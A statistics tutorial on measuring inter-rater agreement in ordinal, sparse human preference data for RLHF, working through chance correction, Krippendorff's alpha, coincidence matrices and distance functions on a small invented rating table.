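# Measuring inter-rater agreement in ordinal, sparse human preference data

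## Preference labels and what agreement between raters means

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items independently give them the same labels. Researchers in content analysis, psychometrics and computational linguistics use it to check whether hand-labelled data are consistent enough to use. Language model developers now report it for preference data, which are records of which of several model-written responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these data to train a reward model that gives each response a numerical score, then use the scores to train the language model.

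Most preference data consist of comparisons, each with one prompt and two candidate responses. This report calls the people who label them raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators, coders or labellers. Preference data differ from the usual textbook case in two ways. Raters often record how much better one response is than the other, so the labels have an order that a measure of agreement should take into account. Each rater also labels only a small part of the collection.

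### How raters record a preference

In a forced choice, the rater reads two responses and picks one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) observe in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* that most recent work trains reward models on such binary comparisons alone. A rater who sees no difference must still pick, and the resulting label is identical to one from a rater with a strong preference.

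Allowing ties adds a third option to the choice between two responses. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) codes the outcome as 1, −1 or 0, where 0 marks indifference. The paper says that human preference datasets seldom allow the 0 because it seems to convey nothing useful about the two responses. Yet raters do choose ties when they can. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, and 148 of the 821 judgements left after quality filtering (18%) were ties.

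A signed preference scale records direction and strength in one number. Participants in that study chose between "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better", which map onto −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, has similar labels. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four raters per comparison name the better response or a tie, then mark any preference as slight or significant. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero, plus a separate code for "neither response is valid". Their released data still contain zeros because they average several labels and round the result, so a mixture of +1 and −1 can become 0. They exclude comparisons scored 0 from reward model training.

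Raters can also score each response separately, and the analyst then derives the preference by subtraction. In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset, raters gave every response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues read a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether the choice of format matters by having 33 raters, recruited through a graduate course, label 720 comparisons in both formats, with two raters on each comparison. The two raters agreed on the preference (A, B or neither) 54% of the time with separate scores and 59% of the time with direct comparison, so neither format was clearly more reliable. Each rater's own preferences matched across the two formats in only 60% of cases. On raw matches, a person who changes format can disagree with their own earlier labels about as often as with another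 person's. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Finally, a rater can rank several responses at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed raters four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. These comparisons are far from independent, because they all come from one person in one task. When the team shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from each prompt together as a single training element. The same dependence affects any measure of agreement that counts these pairs.

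### What a reward model does with the labels

A reward model assigns a score r_A to response A and a score r_B to response B. The Bradley-Terry formula, the usual choice for this step, converts the difference into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the best-fitting lead for that comparison is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they all pick A, the fit keeps improving as the lead grows. The basic formula has no term for ties or for the distinction between "slightly" and "much", so the strength of preference that raters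 recorded is not used unless the developer extends the formula or weights the examples.

### Labels with an order but no fixed spacing

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard terms for types of measurement scale in the early 1940s. On a nominal scale, the labels are only names, such as "too long", "inaccurate" and "impolite" as reasons for rejecting a response, so any one-to-one renaming preserves all the information. An ordinal scale adds an order, and any relabelling must keep that order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also stand for equal differences, so only the unit and the zero point can change without losing information.

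Signed preference labels are ordinal. "Much better" is stronger than "slightly better", but the labelling procedure doesn't guarantee that the step from a tie to "slightly better" equals the step from "slightly better" to "much better". This affects how disagreements compare. If one pair of raters gives +2 and +1 and another gives +1 and −1, subtraction puts the first pair 1 apart and the second 2 apart, so the second disagreement looks worse. If the labels −2, −1, 0, +1, +2 are replaced with −10, −1, 0, +1, +10, which keeps their order, the first pair is 9 apart and the second is still 2 apart, so the first disagreement looks worse. The order of the labels isn't enough to determine which disagreement is more serious without also choosing a spacing between them.

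Many teams assume a spacing between labels without saying so. Wang and colleagues average their labels, which assumes that every one-point step is the same size. Because their scale has no zero, −1 and +1 are neighbouring options on the rater's screen but 2 apart in the arithmetic, twice the gap between +1 and +2. The wider gap may well be appropriate, since it separates opposite preferences, but it is a decision about spacing and should be presented as one. Statisticians have long argued over how strictly to apply Stevens's categories. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use the categories to guide the design of statistical software ignore the classical criticisms. On the more permissive view, analysts can use averages and squared differences with ordinal labels, but they should still state the spacing they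 assume.

### A small data set with gaps

The following invented data set has five raters, R1 to R5, and six comparisons, P1 to P6. Labels run from −2 (first response much better) through 0 (tie) to +2 (second response much better). An empty cell means the rater never saw the comparison.

| Rater | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | +2 | | −2 | | +1 | |
| R2 | +1 | +1 | | | | |
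| R3 | | −1 | −2 | | | |
| R4 | | | −1 | 0 | | |
| R5 | | | | +2 | +1 | −1 |

The table has 30 cells and 12 ratings, so 60% of it is empty. Five raters form ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs (R2 with R4, R2 with R5, R3 with R5) have no comparison in common. The other seven pairs share exactly one each. R1 and R2, for example, share only P1, which is too little to judge how well they agree in general. P6 has only one rating, so it provides no evidence about agreement.

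Real collections are much sparser. HelpSteer3-Preference had more than 6,400 raters, and Wang and colleagues required three to five for each comparison. A full table of raters by comparisons would therefore have ratings in fewer than one in a thousand cells. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, every participant judged responses that drew on their own history, so each comparison had one natural rater and the whole dataset resembles P6. The researchers could check consistency only by asking some participants to repeat their judgements.

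### Percentage agreement and the chance baseline

The most direct measure is percentage agreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data, defines it as the number of items on which raters give the same label, divided by the total number of items. This definition works for two raters who label every item. When some ratings are missing and the number of ratings per comparison varies, one can instead count pairs of ratings on the same comparison. A comparison with m ratings yields m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

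P1, P2, P4 and P5 yield one pair of ratings each and P3 yields three, for a total of seven. The two −2 labels on P3 match exactly, as do the two +1 labels on P5, so percentage agreement is 2/7, or 29%. P3 supplies nearly half of these pairs. Averaging the share of matching pairs within each of the five comparisons that have at least two ratings gives (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 0 + 1)/5, or 27%. The difference is small here, but a report should state which figure it gives, because a few heavily rated comparisons can dominate the first.

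Both figures count the mismatch on P1 (+2 against +1) the same as the mismatch on P2 (+1 against −1), although the raters of P1 prefer the same response and the raters of P2 prefer different ones. It is also hard to tell whether either figure is high or low, because some labels would match by chance even if nobody read the responses.

A case with two labels shows how large this second effect can be. Suppose two raters label 100 comparisons as "first better" or "second better" without reading them, and each independently picks "first" 90% of the time. On average, they both pick "first" on 81 comparisons (0.9 × 0.9) and both pick "second" on 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they agree on 82%. If they had picked each label equally often, they would have agreed on 50% on average. Raw agreement of 82% is therefore fairly good when raters use both labels equally, but no better than chance when they favour one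 label this strongly.

Chance correction removes the baseline. Its general form is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the agreement in the data and "expected" is the agreement that a stated model of chance predicts. The numerator is the gain over chance and the denominator is the largest gain possible. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and agreement below it gives a negative value. For the careless raters the result is (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0. For two raters who also match on 82% of comparisons but use both labels equally often, it is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64. One can also write the formula as 1 − (1 − observed)/(1 − expected), a ratio of disagreements, and Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that accepts missing ratings, starts from that version.

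The coefficient's value depends on how expected agreement is calculated. The simplest model assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often. One of the earliest coefficients, the S of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein (1954), uses this model. With five labels, expected agreement is 1/5, so S for the running data set is (2/7 − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5) = 0.11. Other coefficients estimate expected agreement from the labels that raters used, so their values can differ from S for the same table.

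Correcting for chance changes published agreement figures considerably. Ouyang and colleagues report raw agreement of 72.6% among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group of raters. If the choices were binary and split evenly between the two responses, chance agreement would be 50%, and 72.6% would correct to 0.45. Dsouza and Kovatchev give enough information to estimate chance agreement for their direct comparisons. Their raters preferred A in 43% of cases, B in 37% and neither in 20%, so two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 36% of the time (0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20²). The raw agreement of 59% then corrects to about 0.36. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40 for the same labels, using a weighted kappa, a two-rater coefficient that also gives partial credit when one rater records a preference and the other records none.

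### Reliability and validity

Chance correction accounts for lucky matches, but it doesn't show that raters who agree are right. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, separates reliability, the consistency of an instrument, from validity, its correctness relative to a desired standard. In his example, a mercury thermometer varies by 0.1 °C between readings and an infrared one varies by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but it could still read two degrees too high every time, and repeated readings would not reveal the error. Agreement studies rest on the assumption that data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree, as Artstein and Poesio explain to computational linguists in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*. Validity needs other evidence, such as an expert's check of the facts in a response.

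Raters can agree on the wrong answer when they share a bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two biases that are common in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. If every rater favors longer answers, agreement will be high and the reward model will learn to reward length. A single rater can also be consistently mistaken. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. That person's labels will be stable from one session to the next, so repeating questions will not expose the misunderstanding.

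Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any preference, or construct one on the spot. Consistent with this, ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and favoured the same response in only 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first answered "much better" and 59% where they had answered "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that a weak label may carry little stable information even about the person who gave it, so there is little reason to expect two different raters to agree more often on such comparisons.

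Low agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are bad. One MultiPref prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. Raters who disagree about them may want different amounts of detail. Zhang and colleagues judge that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements in the two datasets they studied, so training the raters further would remove only some of the disagreements.

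An agreement figure also depends on how the developers handled disagreements before computing it. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, computed after they kept only the three labels per comparison that agreed best and dropped comparisons where even those three differed by more than two points. They cite this filtering, strict recruitment and quality control as reasons for the high value. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, filtering alone raised weighted kappa on five-point labels from 0.43 for all comparisons to 0.72 once they removed the 13% on which the two raters differed by three or four points.

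## Krippendorff's alpha, computed step by step

Krippendorff's alpha compares how much ratings of the same comparison differ with how much ratings differ when paired at random across all comparisons. If ratings of the same comparison are much closer together than random pairs, the labels must reflect something about the comparisons themselves. The coefficient comes from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts, images or recordings into categories.

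*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a procedure that works with any number of raters, missing labels, and any distance function, which measures how serious a disagreement between two labels is. The simplest distance function is 0 if two labels match and 1 if they don't. It ignores the order of preference labels, but it keeps the arithmetic short, and the steps are the same for any other distance function.

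### The coincidence matrix

The first step is to discard any rating that is the only one for its comparison. In the running data set, this removes P6, which has a single rating of −1. That leaves 11 pairable ratings on five comparisons: two of −2, two of −1, one of 0, four of +1 and two of +2. The estimate of chance disagreement also excludes the −1 on P6, even though it is a valid label.

The next step is to list every ordered pair of ratings on the same comparison. P1 yields both (+2, +1) and (+1, +2), so it makes no difference which rater comes first. A comparison with m ratings yields m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair counts as 1/(m − 1). P1, P2, P4 and P5 have two ratings each, so each of their pairs counts as 1. P3 has three ratings and six ordered pairs: (−2, −2) twice, (−2, −1) twice and (−1, −2) twice. Each of the six counts as 1/2.

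Adding up the pairs gives the coincidence matrix:

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The row totals equal the label counts because dividing by m − 1 makes every rating count once. P3 adds 3 to the grand total, and each of the others adds 2. Without dividing, P3 would add 6, and a comparison with ten ratings would add 90.

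Matching pairs lie on the diagonal, which sums to 3 out of 11, or 27.3%. This is between the two percentage agreement figures calculated earlier, because each comparison now counts in proportion to its number of ratings.

Most two-rater coefficients start from a contingency table, with one rater's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns. The running data set would need seven such tables, one for each pair of raters who share a comparison. A single coincidence matrix can replace them because it doesn't record who gave which label.

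### Observed and expected disagreement

Observed disagreement, D_o, is the average distance between ratings of the same comparison. When the distance is 0 for matching ratings and 1 for different ones, D_o is the share of the matrix total that lies off the diagonal, which is 8/11, or 0.727.

Expected disagreement, D_e, is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool. One can picture the 11 ratings written on slips of paper. Someone draws a slip, keeps it, and draws another. There are 11 × 10 = 110 ordered ways to do this. If the first slip is one of the four +1 labels, any of the seven slips with other labels gives a mismatch, which makes 28 mismatched draws. The other labels contribute 18 (−2), 18 (−1), 10 (0) and 18 (+2), so the total is 92 and D_e = 92/110, or 0.836. Then

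alpha = 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − (8/11)/(92/110) = 0.13.

Raters of the same comparison disagreed only 13% less often than two ratings picked at random.

The general formulas need a few symbols. Let c and k stand for any two labels and d(c, k) for the distance between them. Krippendorff writes this distance as δ², because for numerical labels it is usually a squared difference. Let m_u be the number of ratings on comparison u. Then

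o_ck = the sum over comparisons u of (number of ordered c–k pairs in u) / (m_u − 1),

n_c = the sum of row c of the matrix, which is the number of pairable ratings with label c,

n = the total number of pairable ratings,

D_o = (1/n) × the sum over all c and k of o_ck d(c, k),

D_e = 1/(n(n − 1)) × the sum over all c and k of n_c n_k d(c, k).

Identical labels have distance 0, so the diagonal adds nothing to either sum. The matrix is symmetric, so summing one triangle is enough. The running data set has 4 coincidences above the diagonal, and the products n_c n_k for the ten pairs of different labels sum to 46. Alpha is therefore 1 − 10 × 4/46, which is again 0.13.

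Alpha can depend heavily on a few ratings. If the second rating on P1 were +2 instead of +1, alpha for the running data set would be 0.36. Krippendorff's own example has four raters, 12 items and 40 pairable ratings, with an alpha of 0.743 for the match-or-mismatch distance. One item received a different label from each of its four raters and accounts for half of the observed disagreement. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, a paper on software for computing the coefficient, found that alpha rises to 0.857 without that item. It is worth checking whether a few items produce most of the disagreement before blaming a low alpha on the instructions or the raters in general.

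### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

As with other chance-corrected coefficients, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement (D_o = 0) and an alpha of 0 means chance-level agreement (D_o = D_e). Alpha would be close to 0 if raters couldn't tell the comparisons apart, or if they drew their labels at random from the common pool.

A negative alpha means that ratings of the same comparison differ more than ratings paired at random. González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, interpret it as evidence that coders consistently give different judgements. This interpretation is too strong for small data sets. Raters who label at random get an alpha of 0 on average, so their alpha will often be negative. If none of the pairs in the running data set had matched, alpha would have been −0.20. Krippendorff attributes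 negative values to both sampling error and systematic disagreement.

In preference data, a strongly negative alpha is a good reason to look for a mistake in the labelling. Suppose two raters label 10 comparisons "first better" or "second better", and each rater uses each label five times. If they would have agreed on every comparison but one of them reads the scale backwards, alpha is −0.9. Correcting that rater's labels raises it to 1.

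Alpha is undefined when every pairable rating has the same label, because D_o and D_e are both 0. The raters agree perfectly, but there is no evidence that they would have given a different kind of comparison another label.

### Why the labels go into one pool

To find D_e, the analyst pools all the raters' labels and ignores who gave them. Hayes and Krippendorff justify this in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (2007) by arguing that a reliability study should establish whether other people with the same instructions would produce the same data. On this view, the raters are interchangeable, and their identities and number shouldn't affect the result. If one rater says "much better" far more often than another, the difference counts as disagreement.

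González-Prieto and colleagues give an example where this choice matters. Two researchers decided whether each of 15 studies should go into a literature review. One said yes to 4 studies, and the other said yes to the same 4 and 5 more, so they agreed on 10. Alpha, which calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels (13 yes and 17 no), is 0.34. Cohen's kappa, which calculates it from each rater's own share of yes and no labels, is 0.39. Kappa is higher because its baseline already allows for some disagreement between a strict rater and a lenient one.

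The single pool reasonably matches how developers use the data in most reward model training. They usually combine labels from many people and train one model on them, without including rater identity as an input. A difference between strict and lenient raters then becomes noise or bias in the training set, so it makes sense to count it as disagreement. Sparse data is another reason to pool, since no rater in the running example has more than three ratings, which is far too few to estimate individual habits.

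Alpha cannot show where disagreement comes from. One careless rater among many careful ones can produce the same value as a group of slightly inconsistent raters. An analyst has to check which rater gave each rating to tell these cases apart.

### The n − 1 term

The divisor in D_e is n(n − 1) because a rating cannot be paired with itself. If the person drawing slips put the first one back, they could draw it again. This would add 11 possible draws to the original 110, all of them matches, so chance agreement would appear to be 29/121 (24%) instead of 18/110 (16%).

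With that inflated baseline, the coefficient for the running data set would be 0.04 instead of 0.13. The error is also systematic. Across all possible shuffles of the 11 pairable ratings among their places in the table, the average D_o equals D_e exactly, so alpha averages 0. Without the correction, alpha would average −1/(n − 1), or −0.10, and raters who labelled at random would appear to do worse than chance.

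If K is the uncorrected coefficient, computed from the same matrix but with n² in place of n(n − 1), then

alpha = K + (1 − K)/n.

The correction therefore shrinks as the dataset grows. For the 15 studies in the literature review, it raises the value from 0.32 to 0.34. With 11,000 pairable ratings and a K of at least 0, the difference is less than 0.0001. The correction can still matter in large preference datasets when developers report agreement separately for a language or topic with only a few dozen ratings.

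*On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (Gwet, 2015) rewrites alpha in terms of agreement and applies the same correction to observed agreement instead of chance agreement. Chance agreement is now calculated with replacement, which gives 29/121 for the running data set. Observed agreement becomes (1 − 1/n) × 3/11 + 1/n, or 41/121. The usual formula for chance correction then gives (41 − 29)/(121 − 29) = 0.13, as before.

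Written this way, alpha closely resembles Fleiss' kappa, an older coefficient for more than two raters. The small-sample term raises alpha, but alpha can still be lower than Fleiss' kappa when some ratings are missing, because the two coefficients give different weights to items with different numbers of ratings. For Krippendorff's 12-item example, which has missing ratings, Gwet reports 0.743 for alpha and 0.761 for Fleiss' kappa.

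### Alpha as an intraclass correlation

When labels are numbers and the distance is the squared difference between them, alpha also measures how much of the variation in ratings lies between items. Hughes derives this from a standard statistical model in which the rating of item i by rater j is

Y_ij = μ + τ_i + ε_ij.

Here μ is the overall mean, τ_i is item i's deviation from it, and ε_ij is the error in a single rating. The item effects and errors are independent and normally distributed around 0, with variances σ_τ² and σ_ε². This is a one-way random-effects model, where "one-way" means that ratings are grouped only by item. The model has no rater term, so any tendency of one rater to give higher labels is included in the error, which is consistent with the pooling of labels in D_e.

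Two ratings of the same item share τ_i and nothing else that varies. Their covariance is therefore σ_τ², and each has a total variance of σ_τ² + σ_ε². Dividing one by the other gives their correlation, called the intraclass correlation:

σ_τ² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²) = 1 − σ_ε² / (σ_τ² + σ_ε²).

It is the share of the variance that lies between items. To estimate it from N items with m ratings each, Hughes replaces the two variances on the right with

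within-item variance = the sum of (Y_ij − mean of item i)² / (N(m − 1)),

total variance = the sum of (Y_ij − overall mean)² / (Nm − 1).

An algebraic identity connects these formulas, which contain means, to D_o and D_e, which contain only differences between pairs of ratings. For any q numbers, the sum of squared deviations from their mean equals the sum of squared differences over all ordered pairs, divided by 2q. For the numbers 1 and 3, whose mean is 2, the deviations give 1 + 1 = 2 and the pairs give (4 + 4)/4 = 2. Applying the identity to each item separately turns the within-item variance into D_o/2, and applying it to all the ratings together turns the total variance into D_e/2. The factors of 1/2 cancel, so the estimate is 1 − D_o/D_e.

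For the running data set, squared differences give D_o = 20/11 and D_e = 476/110. Halving these gives variances of 0.91 within comparisons and 2.16 overall, so alpha is 1 − 0.91/2.16 = 0.58. The within-comparison variance is an average weighted by the number of ratings in each comparison, since these numbers differ. On this measure, about 58% of the variance lies between comparisons.

The match with the model is approximate in small samples. Ratings of the same item are correlated, so the formula for total variance slightly underestimates σ_τ² + σ_ε², and alpha tends to be a little lower than the usual analysis-of-variance estimate of the intraclass correlation. The difference disappears with many items. Labels on a five-point scale are not normally distributed, but the calculation doesn't require them to be.

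The variance formula also shows that alpha depends on the choice of items as well as the raters. Suppose the error variance is 1. If the comparisons differ widely and σ_τ² is 4, the intraclass correlation is 4/5, or 0.80. If they are more alike and σ_τ² is 1, it falls to 0.50, although the raters are just as consistent. A developer who replaces easy comparisons between a strong and a weak model with close comparisons between two good responses should therefore expect a lower alpha, even with the same people and instructions. The lower value alone would not show that the raters had become less careful.

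### The 0.667 and 0.800 cut-offs

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Krippendorff observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tend to be insignificant when coding reliability is below 0.8. His observation concerned this particular use of coded data and assumed that disagreements were random. Computational linguists later adopted the threshold for other coefficients and purposes.

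Reidsma and Carletta argue that the rule is irrelevant to data used for training classifiers. They simulated coders who made errors, then trained a neural network on their labels. Random errors did little harm even when agreement was low, because they contained no pattern for the network to learn. When the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Tests against the coders' own labels then overstated its accuracy, in some cases even with agreement above 0.8. They used Cohen's kappa for the main results but report that alpha makes little difference. The simulation used a single input feature and five categories, so it doesn't yield a threshold for reward models, but it gives good reason to doubt that 0.8 is either necessary or sufficient for training data.

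Krippendorff advises setting the minimum according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. A developer might accept more disagreement in labels that adjust a chatbot's tone than in labels that determine which medical answers it learns to give. Hughes also suggests that the appropriate threshold may depend on context, but he interprets his examples with a finer set of verbal grades, in which values above 0.6 and up to 0.8 are "substantial". An alpha of 0.65 would count as substantial agreement on that scale, but under the 0.667 rule it would be grounds for discarding the data. González-Prieto and colleagues report doubts about whether such finer grades are valid for alpha.

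A team should consider how precisely it has measured alpha as well as what minimum to require. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles, with an alpha of 0.76. They estimated about a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. They consider testing whether alpha differs from zero irrelevant here, because agreement can be clearly better than chance and still too poor for the intended use.

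Rare labels need especially large samples. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for the qualitative research program ATLAS.ti, recommends enough data for at least five chance agreements on each label. If two raters each use "much better" for 10% of comparisons, they will both use it by chance on 1% of them, so five chance agreements would require about 500 comparisons.

The choice of distance can also decide whether data pass a threshold. Krippendorff's 12-item example has an alpha of 0.743 when labels are compared only as matching or not matching, and 0.849 when the distance is the squared difference between them. A claim that preference labels reached an alpha of 0.800 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance was used.

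## Distance functions for ordered labels

Alpha for the running data set rose from 0.13 to 0.58 when squared differences replaced the match-or-mismatch distance. The ratings were the same, but squared differences give a disagreement between −2 and +2 more weight than one between +1 and +2, whereas the match-or-mismatch distance treats them equally. The analyst therefore has to choose the distance carefully.

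### What a valid distance needs

A distance function for alpha must be zero for identical labels, never negative, and symmetric. The first condition ensures that perfect agreement gives D_o = 0 and an alpha of 1. Symmetry means that the distance from +2 to +1 equals the distance from +1 to +2. The coincidence matrix counts every pair in both orders, so if an analyst supplied an asymmetric function, alpha would use the average of the two directions.

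The distance function doesn't have to satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than one through a third point. Squared differences violate it. The distances from −2 to 0 and from 0 to +2 are 4 each, but the distance from −2 to +2 is 16. This does no harm, because alpha only averages distances between pairs and never adds them up along a path. Hughes notes more generally that a symmetric distance function is enough, even if it isn't a mathematical metric.

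*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of how consistently language models judge text, adds the condition that different labels must have a distance above 0. This is usually sensible, but the formula doesn't require it. An analyst can treat two labels as equivalent by setting their distance to 0, as long as some of the labels in the data remain a positive distance apart. An alpha of 1 then means that any disagreements were between labels the analyst treated as equivalent.

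Multiplying every distance by the same number changes D_o and D_e by the same factor, so alpha stays the same whether the largest distance on a scale is 1, 16 or 81.

### Nominal, absolute and squared differences

The three simplest functions are

nominal: d(c, k) = 0 if c = k, and 1 otherwise,

absolute difference: d(c, k) = |c − k|,

squared difference: d(c, k) = (c − k)².

The nominal distance ignores order, while the absolute and squared differences treat the labels as numbers. On the five-point preference scale, a disagreement between −2 and +2 counts as much as four one-step disagreements under the absolute difference and 16 under the squared difference. Squaring therefore makes alpha much more sensitive to a few extreme disagreements.

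Both functions also need a numerical spacing between labels. According to the textbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, labels that are words are usually numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on in ascending order. Numbering the preference labels from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2 has no effect, because every difference stays the same. But changing the spacing to −10, −1, 0, +1 and +10, as in the earlier example, lowers squared-difference alpha for the running data set from 0.58 to 0.40.

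One way to choose among the three is by how the developer will combine the labels. The mean of several ratings minimizes the total squared difference from them, the median minimizes the total absolute difference, and the most common label minimizes the number of mismatches. This gives developers who average their labels a reason to report the squared difference, and those who take a majority vote a reason to report the nominal one.

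### Krippendorff's rank-based distance

Krippendorff defines a distance for ordinal data that doesn't require numerical labels. It counts how many ratings lie between two labels in the pooled data, including half of the ratings at each end, and squares the result:

d(c, k) = (n_c + … + n_k − (n_c + n_k)/2)².

The sum runs over the counts of every label from c to k in order. In the running data set, the counts from −2 to +2 are 2, 2, 1, 4 and 2. The labels from −1 to +1 have 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 ratings between them. Subtracting half of the ratings at the two ends, (2 + 4)/2 = 3, leaves 4, so the distance is 16. The full set of distances is:

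| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 4 | 12.25 | 36 | 81 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 2.25 | 16 | 49 |
| 0 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 30.25 |
| +1 | 36 | 16 | 6.25 | 0 | 9 |
| +2 | 81 | 49 | 30.25 | 9 | 0 |

A simpler way to get the same numbers is to sort the 11 ratings from lowest to highest and give tied ratings their average rank. The two −2 ratings share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The other labels get 3.5, 5, 7.5 and 10.5. Each entry in the table is the squared difference between two of these ranks. Rank-based alpha is therefore squared-difference alpha with the labels replaced by their average ranks.

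Because only ranks matter, any relabelling that preserves the order leaves alpha unchanged. Rank-based alpha for the running data set is 0.48 whether the top label is +2 or +10. An option that nobody used also makes no difference, as Krippendorff shows by adding an empty rank to his example. This is useful for a scale such as the one in HelpSteer3-Preference, which runs from −3 to +3 with no zero. The squared difference between −1 and +1 is 4 if the labels keep those numbers and 1 if the analyst renumbers them from 1 to 6, but the rank-based distance is the same in both cases.

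The disadvantage is that the spacing now depends on how often raters used each label. In the table, the distance from +1 to +2 is 9 and the distance from −1 to 0 is 2.25, because raters used +1 and +2 more often than −1 and 0. The first disagreement therefore counts four times as much as the second, though the labels' meanings don't justify this. The same disagreement can also have different distances in the English and German parts of a dataset if their label counts differ. An analyst who wants to compare the two parts would do better to fix the distances in advance.

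The rank-based distance reduces to the squared difference in rank position when raters use all the labels equally often, but not in general. Haldar and Hockenmaier write that it usually does, and apply it to MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot conversations with three labels: the first model is better, the second model is better, or a tie. With three labels, the two functions give the same alpha whenever the first and second models win equally often, however common ties are. If the first model wins 60% of the time, the second wins 20% and the rest are ties, the rank-based distance between "first" and "tie" is four times the distance between "tie" and "second". Randomising which response appears first would normally prevent this by keeping the two outer labels about equally common.

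### Custom distances

An analyst can also write down a distance for every pair of labels. For five labels, this is a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ten values to choose. These values show how serious the analyst considers each disagreement, so readers can dispute that judgment.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to recommend one of five courses of action in written crisis scenarios, and repeated every prompt five times. They measured each model's stability by computing alpha with the five runs as the raters. The options fell into three tiers: no escalation, conventional force (threatened or used) and nuclear force (threatened or used). The distance between two options was 0 if they were in the same tier and 1 otherwise.

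Under this distance, two runs count as agreeing completely if one recommends threatening a nuclear strike and the other recommends carrying it out. For Llama 4 Maverick, alpha was 0.62. All five runs chose the same tier on 54% of prompts but the same option on only 36%, so alpha mainly measures agreement on the tier, not on the option within it. Jensen and colleagues report the share of identical answers next to alpha, which lets readers see the difference. The distance also ignores the order of the tiers, since the "no escalation" tier is as far from conventional force as from nuclear force. Setting the distance between the outermost tiers to 4 would have taken the order into account.

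The same idea applies to preference labels. If −2 and −1 form one tier, 0 another, and +1 and +2 a third, alpha measures agreement on direction and ignores strength. With these tiers, alpha is 0.41 for the running data set.

Krippendorff also provides a ready-made distance for bipolar scales, which have two opposite ends:

d(c, k) = (c − k)² / ((c + k − 2c_min)(2c_max − c − k)),

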